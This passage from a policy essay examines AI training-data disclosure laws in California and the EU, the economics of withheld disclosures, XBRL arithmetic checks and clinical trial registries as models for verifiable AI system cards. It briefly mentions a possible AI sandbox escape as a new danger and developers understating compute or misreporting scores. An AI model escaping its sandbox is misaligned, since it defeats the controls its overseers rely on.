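xAI, the developer of Grok, went to court instead. It sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the state is forcing it to speak, and that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources as a guide when choosing their own training data. California replies that the summaries are factual information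 about a product and that xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to publish.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Popular AI reports that a federal appeals court heard the company's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so developers still have to publish. xAI has also posted a summary, but it names only broad groups of data.

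A competitor could probably learn little from five paragraphs like OpenAI's. The trade-secret argument would be stronger if California demanded more detail, and the law's wording doesn't settle how much the state can demand. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where that power ends.

### The EU prescribes a template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using an official template. The European Commission released the template in July 2025, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls it a "common minimal baseline". The six-page template covers general information, data sources and data processing. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models,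 has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

The fields do elicit details that OpenAI left out of its California statement. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, the company states that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names its web crawler (the program that collects pages) and three earlier models whose output it used for training. It answers "no" to training on people's conversations with the model itself and "yes" to training on data from its other products.

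OpenAI did not complete other fields as the template instructed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the template tells developers to list the top 10% of domain names they scraped, ranked by amount of content. OpenAI entered categories such as "legal and government resources" and named no domains. When asked whether it had concluded commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, it ticked "Other", then ticked text, image, video and audio in the next row, which begins "If yes". A simple validation rule would have rejected both answers, but OpenAI published the summary as a PDF, which accepts any entry.

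The two OpenAI documents also appear to conflict on dates. The California statement puts the start of data collection at about 2018, while the EU summary gives the period of crawled data as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so someone else presumably collected the earliest pages. Neither document explains the difference.

The template would replace the invented developer's figure of 15 trillion tokens in claim (b) with a tick beside "more than 10 trillion", which is less precise. It would make claim (c) easier to check, because the publisher of news archive X could look for its website in the list of domains. Finding it would disprove the claim, but its absence would prove little, since the site might fall outside the top 10% or the developer might have bought a dataset containing the articles from somebody else.

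#### How developers filled it in

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found only five, one of which, for Microsoft's Phi-4, was not labelled as an AI Act summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five on 242 points, each worth 1, 0.5 or 0 before weighting. The summary for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with every field filled in and inapplicable sections marked as such. The Phi-4 summary scored lowest. In answer to a question about whether public data was used in training, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

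Some errors were innocent. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 left out the field for synthetic data from models on the market and put that information in the field for models not on the market. A reader can work out what was meant, but a program collecting answers would record the information incorrectly. Blankvoort and colleagues had difficulty with their own scoring because the template leaves so much room for narrative answers.

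More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The one for GPT-5.2 is dated July 30, 2026, three days before the deadline. By August 7, the researchers' group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39, and AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists their flaws. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most reported using Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but did not state which dated version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Mistral had not named its crawler, and website owners need the name to block it.

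AI Accountability Lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries and lists 46 more models that the lab thinks need one. Small open projects earn most of the As. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have a C and a D+. The grades are strict because the method treats optional fields as compulsory. A high grade can also reflect a simple case. Bria AI, for example, reported using only licensed data, which leaves much less to fill in. The researchers graded the summaries as written and did not check them against the training data.

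The AI Office is unlikely to do that checking routinely. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Commission will not audit the content itself but can act on complaints. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests included questions about copyright.

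Even so, the template has one clear advantage over California's law. It has a field for crawled domains, so the researchers could count how many developers had failed to name theirs. California's law requires developers to summarise their sources, so a reader who finds only broad categories cannot identify a specific field left blank.

### Which answers anyone can verify

Shen and colleagues sort data disclosures into five levels according to what the developer hands over. The examples in the table apply these levels to the invented news archive.

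| Level | What the developer provides | Example | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Information about the datasets | "Our data includes news articles." | Very little with access to the model alone |
| 1b | Information about how it got the data | "We licensed all our news articles." | Wait for a publisher who knows otherwise to complain |
| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about particular items | "Archive X is not in the data." | Confirm the answer only with access to the data |
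| 2b | Part of the data | 10,000 sample articles | Test whether the developer used them, but not what else it used |
| 2c | All of the data | Every article | Search for archive X, if the data really is complete |

AB 2013 and the EU template both stop at level 1. Level 2a is the useful level for copyright holders, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that mandates it. They say the statistics AB 2013 requires are too general for anyone to verify from the model alone. If a law requires a summary but gives nobody access to the data behind it, developers' answers will therefore be very hard to contradict.

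More access helps, but the question is still not simple. An inspector who searches the data for a sentence from archive X will miss a paraphrase or translation of it. Shen and colleagues also cite work showing that language models can reproduce a passage that was never in their training data by combining fragments. A "no" at level 2a therefore depends on what the developer counts as a match, which the form would also need to define.

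### What a blank field tells a reader

Economists have a well-known argument that readers should treat silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who know their product's quality and can either prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie.

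Suppose five developers each run the 40 break-in exercises, and their models solve 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26, where a lower score is safer. Readers know these five scores but not which developer has which. If everyone leaves the field blank, readers assume the average, 18, for each. The developers with 10 and 14 look worse than they are, so they publish. The three remaining blanks now average 22, which gives the developer with 18 a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 24, so the developer with 22 publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the worst model's field blank, and readers can infer its score.

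If voluntary disclosure always worked, disclosure laws would be unnecessary. It works only when publishing costs nothing and readers know that the developer has a result, agree on which results are good, and trust the results it publishes.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) shows that unravelling can stop early when readers don't know whether the seller has the information. Suppose five more developers never ran the exercises, and their models would also have averaged 18. After the developers with 10, 14 and 18 have published, seven blanks remain, five from untested models and two hiding scores of 22 and 26. Their average is (5 × 18 + 22 + 26) / 7, or about 19.7. The developer with 22 now looks better by staying silent, so unravelling stops and the two worst scores stay hidden.

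Separate codes for "not measured" and "withheld" are useful in practice. If the developers that ran no tests enter "not measured", the other two have to publish their results, admit to withholding them or lie. A reader who sees "withheld" can then assume the worst, as in the original argument.

Shen and colleagues point out that an honest entry about copyrighted training data can expose a developer to a lawsuit. A blank in that field may mean only that the company's lawyers were cautious, so readers who assume the worst will sometimes be wrong.

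Readers must also notice when a developer leaves something out and draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory experiment. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not misreport it. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it, but players often withheld low numbers and revealed high ones. Withholding low numbers raised their earnings because guessers, on average, assumed that a hidden number was higher than it was. Guessers became more sceptical when they got repeated feedback about the hidden numbers, which readers of AI disclosures rarely get.

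Films give similar evidence from outside the laboratory. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied 1,303 films and found that those withheld from critics before release earned 10 to 30% more in US cinemas than comparable films, evidently because some filmgoers did not consider why there were no reviews.

Scoring a form can help readers account for missing answers. Blankvoort and colleagues give an absent answer zero points, so a summary full of gaps gets a poor grade, and a reader who sees only the grade doesn't have to spot the gaps. This seems more reliable than hoping readers will become suspicious by themselves.

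### Where fields fall short

A compulsory field guarantees an answer, but the safest answer is often useless. Shen and colleagues give an example from food labelling. After sesame became an allergen that labels must declare, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little. OpenAI's phrase "may be protected by copyright" is similarly safe, because it holds whether 1% or 90% of the text is copyrighted, and every other developer could use it too.

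Fields also become outdated. The top size bracket for text in the EU template starts at 10 trillion tokens. In 2024, the year before the template appeared, Meta had already reported training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. If the largest developers all choose the top bracket, it no longer distinguishes between them. Existing fields also don't cover new dangers, such as a first sandbox escape. A field for "other incidents" would capture some of these, but developers would again be writing free text and choosing what to mention.

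Some important information doesn't fit well into fields. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) criticizes lists of a dataset's contents for leaving out the practices, standards and reasons behind it. A developer can tick "yes" for filtering illegal content without explaining what its filter misses. The AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of ticking boxes this way to avoid real compliance. That may be unfair to some of them, since the template accepts such answers.

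Trade secrets limit what any public form can reveal. One compromise is to report size ranges, which reveal less to rivals than exact figures would. Another is to split the form, as the Model Documentation Form does, so that regulators see entries that the public does not. The public version could then mark each confidential field with a fifth code, "given to the regulator", so that readers would know that an answer existed and who could check it, even though they couldn't see it.

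## Checking figures against each other, as XBRL does for company accounts

A developer can fill in every field and still get a number wrong. Software can catch some of these errors without outside information, because many numbers in a disclosure depend on one another. Company accounts are the best place to see how well this works. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules requiring listed companies to file their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), and accounting researchers have been studying the results since.

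### How a tagged number works

In XBRL, every reported number is a "fact" that carries its own labels. Here is one for an invented company:

| Part of the fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Company | Example Corp |
| Tag | Assets |
| Value | 340,000,000 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Date or period | December 31, 2014 |
| Precision | Nearest million |

The tag comes from a taxonomy, a shared dictionary of accounting terms that the Financial Accounting Standards Board provides for US companies. Each term has a definition, so software that collects "Assets" from a thousand filings should get the same kind of number from each. A figure can also carry labels, called dimensions, which show that it covers only one subsidiary or line of business.

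Each filing also includes calculation rules, which list the items in each total. Total assets, for example, are the sum of current assets (cash and things the company expects to turn into cash within a year) and noncurrent assets such as buildings. Software can add up the items and compare the result with the reported total.

If no standard tag fits, a company can create a custom one. Software can still read the number but can't compare it with other companies' figures, because nobody else uses the tag.

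At first, companies published their accounts as a web page and filed a tagged copy separately, so the two could differ. In 2018 the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the page, where software can read them while people see ordinary accounts. The SEC phased it in from 2019 to 2021. An AI developer could likewise tag the numbers in a system card and keep the explanations around them.

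### A balance sheet that does not balance

A company's assets must equal its liabilities (what it owes) plus its equity (what is left for the owners). XBRL US, a nonprofit group that supports the standard, publishes free rules that test for this and many other relationships. In the example in XBRL US's *Element Values Are Equal* (2015), a company reports assets of $340 million, but its liabilities and equity come to $350 million. The software handles this in four steps:

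1. It looks for both facts. If either is missing, it skips the check.
2. It rounds both values to the coarser of their two precisions. A figure of 3 million, reported to the nearest million, therefore matches one of 3.1 million reported to the nearest hundred thousand.
3. It compares the two values, with a small tolerance for rounding.
4. If they still differ, it reports both values, along with the date and unit.

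The result does not show which figure is wrong. Someone may have mistyped a number or put the right number under the wrong tag. Further sums can help identify the error. If the company also reports current assets of $140 million and noncurrent assets of $210 million, which add up to $350 million, then the stated total of $340 million does not match two other sets of figures and is probably wrong.

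If a company omits a required figure, the consistency check on that figure cannot run. Consistency rules therefore work best alongside a list of compulsory fields.

Software can sometimes find an omission if the missing item appears elsewhere in the accounts. In an example from XBRL US, a company reports 100,000 for treasury stock, its own shares that it has bought back, but leaves this item out of the calculation of its equity. The software flags the gap because the number appears in one place and not the other, so it would miss the omission if the company had left the number out of both.

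### Why rules need exceptions

Some rules test a single number. Most items in the US taxonomy should have positive values, because the tag already shows whether the item is a debt, a cost or a gain. But printed accounts often put subtracted amounts in parentheses, and people preparing the tagged version may enter these as negative numbers. XBRL US's *Negative Values* (2015) gives the example of accrued liabilities (bills run up but not yet paid) reported as −400,000, which would literally mean that the company owes a negative amount.

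Negative values are sometimes correct, such as when a company adjusts an earlier figure, so the rule skips facts with certain labels. XBRL US also had to shorten the list of items the rule covers. In 2017 it removed severance costs, because a company that overestimates them one year can reverse part of the estimate the next. It also removed "other income", which for an insurer can include investment losses.

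By 2024 there were 138 rules for checking US accounts. One checks thousands of items for negative values, and another tests whether four quarters add up to the year. Pryde, in *XBRL US Data Quality Committee*, estimates that about 70% of a typical rule deals with exceptions. Anyone writing similar rules for AI disclosures would probably also find the arithmetic easy and spend most of their time working out when an odd-looking number is legitimate.

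### What the checks find

In the first filings, the checks mostly found mistakes. Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010) examined filings from the first 400 large companies to use XBRL and found that a quarter contained totals that did not match their parts (*Does it add up?*). The main cause was confusion over debits and credits, which produces numbers with the wrong sign. Such an error can be serious because profit and loss share one tag, in which a positive number means a profit and a negative number means a loss (XBRL International, *Positive and negative values*). The rule against negative values cannot catch a wrong sign in this field because the field allows either sign.

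Companies can run the rules themselves before they file. After XBRL US released its first set of rules, errors of the types they covered fell by 64% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, according to its *DQC Results*. The fall is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and companies could have improved for other reasons. XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* reports a count in which 34% of recent filings had at least one error, though many were minor slips among thousands of tagged items.

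Companies also leave numbers untagged. XBRL International's *Data-quality corner* lists this among the most common tagging faults the SEC raises in letters to companies. In January 2022, for example, the SEC reminded a small company called SmartMetric that it had to use Inline XBRL. The SEC could spot the fault because its rules specify which companies must tag which information.

#### Manipulated earnings

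Mistakes are easier to find than manipulation, because someone who manipulates accounts usually makes sure the figures add up. A common method of manipulation uses accruals, which are income or costs that a company records before any money moves. If a company delivers goods in December and gets paid in February, it properly records the sale in December. But managers have some discretion over accruals. For example, they can raise this year's profit by assuming that nearly all customers will pay their bills.

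Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be, given its business, and treat the rest as "discretionary". Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?*, compared discretionary accruals before and after companies started using XBRL. The SEC had introduced the requirement in three stages, so companies not yet required to comply served as a comparison group. Discretionary accruals fell significantly after adoption. They also tended to be lower at companies that used more standard tags, but not at those that used more custom tags.

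This suggests that managers behave better when outsiders can easily compare their numbers with other companies'. The evidence is indirect, since a large discretionary accrual may reflect an unusual business rather than a dishonest manager. Companies that need many custom tags may also differ in other ways that affect their accruals.

Companies switched to Inline XBRL at different times, which allowed a test of what regulators do with better data. Those with at least $700 million of shares in public hands had to switch in June 2019, at least a year before smaller ones. *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?* (Xu, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, compares the two groups over the four quarters before and after that date, using 19,904 quarterly observations. It examines SEC comment letters, in which staff question something in a company's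 filing. In a typical quarter, 2.5% of companies received a letter about their accounts.

After the switch, the larger companies became more likely to receive a letter, relative to the smaller ones. Their letters also covered more topics and arrived sooner. The effect was strongest in SEC offices with the most companies to review, which fits the idea that tagged filings save staff time. Xu found no such effect when assuming the switch had happened two years earlier, or when comparing two groups of smaller companies that had not yet switched.

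The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Xu puts the increase at 52%, which would raise a rate of 2.5% to about 3.8%, but the regression coefficient behind that figure, 1.074, implies that the odds of getting a letter nearly tripled. A comment letter is only a question, and many are resolved by an explanation from the company. Xu found no change in the quality of the accounts, measured by total accruals. This does not necessarily conflict with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who studied the introduction of tags, while Xu studied a change in where companies put them.

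The clearest cases of detection come from the SEC's enforcement staff, who searched thousands of companies' accounts for signs of manipulated earnings. Ho reports in *XBRL Helps Enforcement Activities*, citing an SEC document of June 2024, that this led to charges against six companies and several people over the previous four years. The SEC accused them of practices meant to artificially meet or beat analysts' forecasts of earnings per share.

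A company that keeps meeting its forecasts by a cent may just be well run. Investigators can use data like this to decide where to look, but they need emails, ledgers and interviews to prove wrongdoing. The SEC credits the data "together with traditional investigative tools".

The SEC staff's later *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) lists other cases. Staff used tagged data in a 2023 foreign bribery action against the Colombian conglomerate Grupo Aval and its subsidiary Corficolombiana, and in an investigation of cybersecurity disclosures that led to charges against four companies in October 2024. Ho reports that, in the Colombian case, the data helped staff see how the accounts had changed from one period to the next. This made the investigation easier, but there is no sign that a failed arithmetic check prompted it. All these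 cases together involve about a dozen of the thousands of companies that file.

### Custom tags and other disappointments

Shared tags should make companies easier to compare, but the early evidence is mixed. *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (Dhole, Lobo and colleagues, 2015) found that comparability declined in the first years after the SEC required XBRL, and that it was lower for companies that used more custom tags. Comparability fell for selling and administrative expenses, where companies have to judge which costs to include, but did not change for depreciation.

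Another study, *Impact of XBRL on Financial Statement Structural Comparability*, found that the statements consistently became more comparable in structure. Both results could be right, since two companies can lay out their accounts in the same way and still put different costs on the same line.

Custom tags would probably be a bigger problem for AI than for accounting, because accounting changes slowly while AI developers add and retire tests with almost every release. A new test has no standard tag, so developers would need a custom one just when outsiders most wanted to compare results. The SEC's staff have a viewer that picks out custom tags, and an AI regulator would want one too. The regulator would also need to turn common custom tags into standard ones much faster than accountants do.

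The SEC also hoped that XBRL would help small investors catch up with large ones, but in the first year it seems to have put them further behind. The gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies that had to use XBRL, which usually means that traders fear others know more than they do. Small trades fell in particular. The likely reason is that large investors already had the software and staff to use the data and small investors did not. The effect may have faded since.

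*Reporting Technologies and Textual Readability* found that the annual reports of the first companies to adopt XBRL became harder to read afterwards, possibly because of the tagging. If the same happened with system cards, readers could lose some of the explanations that make free text useful.

### What tagging costs

XBRL is a modest expense for most companies, although some complained about the cost. In a 2018 survey of 1,032 smaller companies, those that outsourced all the work paid a median of $2,500 a year, according to the SEC report. A survey of 139 companies, many of them larger, found a median of $7,500 for each quarterly report. The SEC estimated in 2023 that outside services and software typically cost smaller companies $1,500 to $5,000 a year and larger ones $5,000 to $30,000.

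Staff time is harder to estimate. The SEC estimates 53 hours per filing, while XBRL US surveyed 26 companies and found about 22 hours. The SEC kept its own figure, partly because such a small survey might not be representative. XBRL US also has a reason to want filing to look quick.

Costs tend to fall as companies gain experience, and small companies' costs dropped by 45% between 2014 and 2017. Even the highest of these figures would be trivial for a developer that trains large models. The cost of the taxonomy is harder to estimate, because people have to agree on what each field means and keep the taxonomy up to date.

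### A consistent lie passes

Suppose the company with the faulty balance sheet corrects its assets to $350 million, so that both sides match. It then invents a $10 million sale to a fictitious customer. The money this customer supposedly owes raises assets to $360 million. The sale also raises profit, and therefore equity, by $10 million (ignoring tax and the cost of the goods). Both sides now total $360 million, and the accounts pass every check described above.

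Companies use double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in at least two places, so a false entry needs a matching false entry. If a company invents a sale, for example, it also has to record a debt from a customer who will never pay. The next year, it has to keep the debt on its books, admit that it won't collect it, or invent a payment, which also means inventing money in a bank account.

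Other people hold records that can expose false accounts. An auditor can ask a customer to confirm a debt and a bank to confirm a balance. Executives who knowingly sign false accounts risk prosecution. The arithmetic checks make lying more laborious, but without audits and penalties a careful liar would have little to worry about, especially since anyone can run the free rules on a false set of accounts before filing it.

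### Doing the sums on an AI disclosure

The invented developer's disclosure has far fewer linked numbers than a set of accounts, but two of its four claims allow a check.

#### The test score

Claim (a) is a score of 71.5% on a 198-question test. If each question is worth one point, the developer must have got a whole number of them right:

- 141 out of 198 is 71.2%.
- 142 out of 198 is 71.7%.

No whole number of correct answers gives 71.5%, so the score cannot come from one ordinary run of the full test. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised this check, the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), to find impossible averages in psychology papers.

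Several innocent explanations are possible. The developer may have run the test twice, got 141 and 142 questions right, and reported the average, which rounds to 71.5%. It may have dropped five questions that the grading software failed to grade and scored 138 out of 193, which is also 71.5%. Or the test may give half marks. A form with fields for the number of runs, the number of questions scored and the marking scheme would let software tell these cases apart.

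This check works best on short tests that are run once. A score reported to one decimal place can be any of 1,001 values from 0.0% to 100.0%, but one run of 198 questions can produce only 199 of them, so about four out of five made-up scores would fail. If the developer averages five runs, 991 of the 1,001 values become possible, and the check is almost useless. Averaging is good practice because it reduces the effect of luck, so the check is weaker for developers who test more carefully.

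#### The computing power

Claim (b) gives 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and 2×10^24 operations. A common rule of thumb links these numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so the total is six. For this model:

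6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is about three times the stated figure. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because "2×10^24" could stand for at most about 2.5×10^24.

The main innocent explanation is that the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The formula should count only these active parameters. If about 22 billion of the 70 billion were active, the result would be close to 2×10^24. The form therefore needs separate fields for total and active parameters. Without them, software would flag every honest developer of a mixture-of-experts model, and people would soon learn to ignore the warning.

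The developer might also have collected 15 trillion tokens but trained on only about 4.8 trillion, which would match the reported computing power. Or it might have made a mistake, or understated the computing power on purpose. It could have a reason to understate it if the true figure were near a legal threshold, such as the 10^25 operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

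A stated figure well above the formula's result would be less suspicious than one well below it, because the formula leaves out some of the work that large models need and developers may count failed or repeated runs. A sensible rule would therefore allow a larger gap above the expected value than below it.

#### What the sums miss

Software can check almost nothing in claims (c) and (d). Claim (c) contains no number, and both figures in claim (d) are twelve whether or not the developer left out other tests. As with the treasury stock, software would detect a missing test only if it affected a figure elsewhere, such as a higher total in another table.

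A dishonest developer could also pass the checks on (a) and (b) easily, by changing the score to 71.7% and the number of tokens to 4.8 trillion. Unlike a company that invents a customer and is left with an unpaid debt in its accounts, the developer would have no later discrepancy to explain.

More linked fields would make it harder to understate the number of operations. Suppose each of the developer's chips performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. The stated 2×10^24 operations would take about 1.4 million chip-hours, while 6.3×10^24 would take about 4.4 million. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, they would use about 1.4 or 4.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A developer that understated its operations would have to understate its chip-hours and electricity too. If it rents its computers, the company that owns them has its own record of the hours, much as a bank has its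 own record of a customer's balance.

Even so, such checks could miss an honest mistake like OpenAI's HealthBench error, because a badly configured test can produce a score that fits everything else in the card.

### Whether AI readers make tags unnecessary

Language models can now read a long, untagged system card and put its numbers in a table in moments, so developers could reasonably ask why they should tag anything.

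One study that the SEC cites tested how accurately a language model reads accounts in different formats. The researchers took 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 and asked the model for 26 items, such as total assets. Markelevich (2025), an accounting professor at Suffolk University and one of the authors, gives these error rates:

| Type of error | Plain text | HTML (web page) | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
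| Any error, main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Any error, notes to the accounts | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Wrong scale | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

The biggest improvement was in scale errors, such as reading thousands as millions. A web page often has "in millions" at the top of a table, far from the number, while an XBRL fact gives the full amount in dollars. Lugo reports in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* that invented figures made up less than 2% of answers when the model was given the filing. Most errors were real numbers that the model had misread or taken from the wrong line, which are harder for a reader to notice than invented ones.

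Lugo gives overall error rates of 18.24% for text, 15.75% for HTML and 9.19% for XBRL. If these rates simply combine the first two rows of the table, the notes must account for about 10% of the answers for text, 8% for HTML and 13% for XBRL. These shares should be equal, since the items were the same in each format. Possible explanations are that the researchers revised the figures between the 2025 summary and the 2026 article, or left out some unusable answers.

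Today's best models probably have lower error rates than these. Markelevich told Lugo that a newer version of Google's Gemini had made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML, but models have improved quickly and there is no obvious reason they should keep misreading tables. If the argument for tags depends on AI being bad at reading, it will therefore get weaker every year.

Checking whether the figures in company accounts are consistent is a different task from reading them, and some language models were still poor at it in 2026. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) altered one number in some copies of the accounts of 43 large US companies and asked models whether the figures were consistent. The main comparison used 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 with an error. In nine of the fourteen completed runs, the model wrongly flagged 95 to 100% of the clean sets. One model flagged no clean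 sets and found all 62 errors, but it found only 79% of errors when Panda rounded the numbers as companies do in real accounts.

Panda gave the models a list of relationships to check, and many of the models apparently treated every sum as if it had to add up, even when some of the items were not shown. One model succeeded, so this is not a fixed limit of the technology. Still, there is little reason to use a language model for a sum that ordinary software does the same way every time. A language model could find the numbers, and fixed rules could then compare them.

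However well a disclosure is read, its meaning can remain unclear. A writer for XBRL International repeatedly asked an AI system with access to XBRL data the same question about companies whose revenue had increased, and got five different results. Several standard tags cover different kinds of revenue, the question did not specify one, and the system chose differently each time. Tags prevent this only if the person asking knows which one to use, but they show that there is a choice to make, which the word "revenue" in free text can hide.

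Tags also make the developer responsible for the meaning of its numbers. If an outsider's software reads "71.5%" in a system card as the result of one run, the developer can reply that it meant an average of two. But if the developer entered "1" in the field for the number of runs, it has made a statement that cannot be true, and it can't say the outsider misread it. Language models could reduce the work by drafting the form from the text for the developer to correct and sign.

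Even the most capable reader cannot extract a number that the developer left out of the text, but a form can at least include a field for it.

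## Recording plans before results, as clinical trial registries do

A form can only cover tests its designers know about. If a developer runs some other test and dislikes the result, outsiders won't know about the test unless the developer recorded the plan for it beforehand. Medical researchers have kept such records for more than twenty years by entering clinical trials in a registry, a public, time-stamped list, before the results are known.

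The biggest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. From 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors required registration for publication in its members' journals, according to *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015).

### How a missing result shows

A registry works in four steps:

1. Before the first patient joins, the researchers enter the treatment and the outcomes, meaning the things they will measure. They mark one or two outcomes as primary, which are the main test of whether the treatment works, and the rest as secondary.
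2. The registry dates the entry and keeps every later version. Researchers can change their plan, but anyone can look up the change.
3. When the trial ends, a deadline starts to run. For the trials it covers, US law gives researchers a year to post results.
4. Anyone can compare the plan with the published paper.

Outsiders therefore know how many trials should have results and which outcomes each paper should contain. They don't need the patients' data to see that a result is missing, although they can't see what the result was.

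Researchers have to name the primary outcome in advance because the more outcomes they measure, the more likely it is that at least one will look like a real effect by chance. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. By the usual standard in medicine, each has a 5% chance of looking like a real effect. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Researchers who choose the primary outcome afterwards can therefore report success for about two in five useless drugs, compared with one in twenty if they choose it first.

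### Sixty-seven trials checked by hand

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they looked for a protocol (the detailed plan) dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if they couldn't find one. One researcher searched the paper for every planned outcome, another checked the work, and a senior team member then repeated it. If a paper declared a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

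The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial. Only nine trials needed no correction. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters needed | Letters published |
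|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Papers in the *New England Journal* did best on primary outcomes but left out more than half of the secondary ones. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter. Goldacre and colleagues mention only one formal correction to a trial, in the *BMJ*.

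### What the journals and researchers replied

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that call for papers to report every planned outcome and explain any changes. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The team had needed up to seven hours per trial to do this. *JAMA* thought that errors in registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. Both journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, yet trials in *JAMA* reported an average of four new outcomes without declaring them as new, and those in the *New England Journal* reported three.

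The editors of *Annals* had a better argument. They wrote that plans can be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT already lets authors change an outcome if they say so in the paper, and the team's letters were about undeclared changes.

In a second *COMPare* paper (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), the team analysed replies from 20 groups of researchers and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. One group wrote that registries often lack room for details of secondary outcomes, but registries set no limit. Another, which had tested drugs for high blood pressure, said it had fixed its outcomes before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients received which drug. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of picking favourable results, because nobody could tell before then which results were favourable.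 But the trial had three conflicting sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, so readers could not tell which plan to hold it to.

The team could find nearly all these discrepancies using public documents, but correcting them depended on editors and authors, most of whom thought no correction was needed.

### Changes hidden in old versions

COMPare covered only six weeks, but broader reviews also find many changes. Jones and colleagues collected 27 earlier studies that compared registry entries with published papers. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Among studies that used the outcomes registered before the trial began, the median was 41%. Of the changes whose effect researchers could judge, about half favoured a statistically significant result.

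An outsider also has to choose the right version of the registry entry. Of 1,746 trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017, 23% had a change to a primary outcome in the registry after the trial started. In a sample of 292 of these trials, 41% of papers differed from the latest entry. Another 14% matched the latest entry, but the entry had changed since the trial started. Anyone who looked only at the latest entry would have missed these changes, though most were minor. Of the 161 papers with a change of any kind, two mentioned it.

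### Checking with language models

Software can now do most of this comparison. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the registry entries of 27,227 drug trials at the start of each trial with the final versions. It flagged changes to primary outcomes in 40.7% of the trials, including 47.7% of those with industry funding and 32.9% of the rest. These rates are approximate. On 100 records that people had also checked, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 for spotting added outcomes but only 0.67 for spotting modified ones, and modifications were the most common change.

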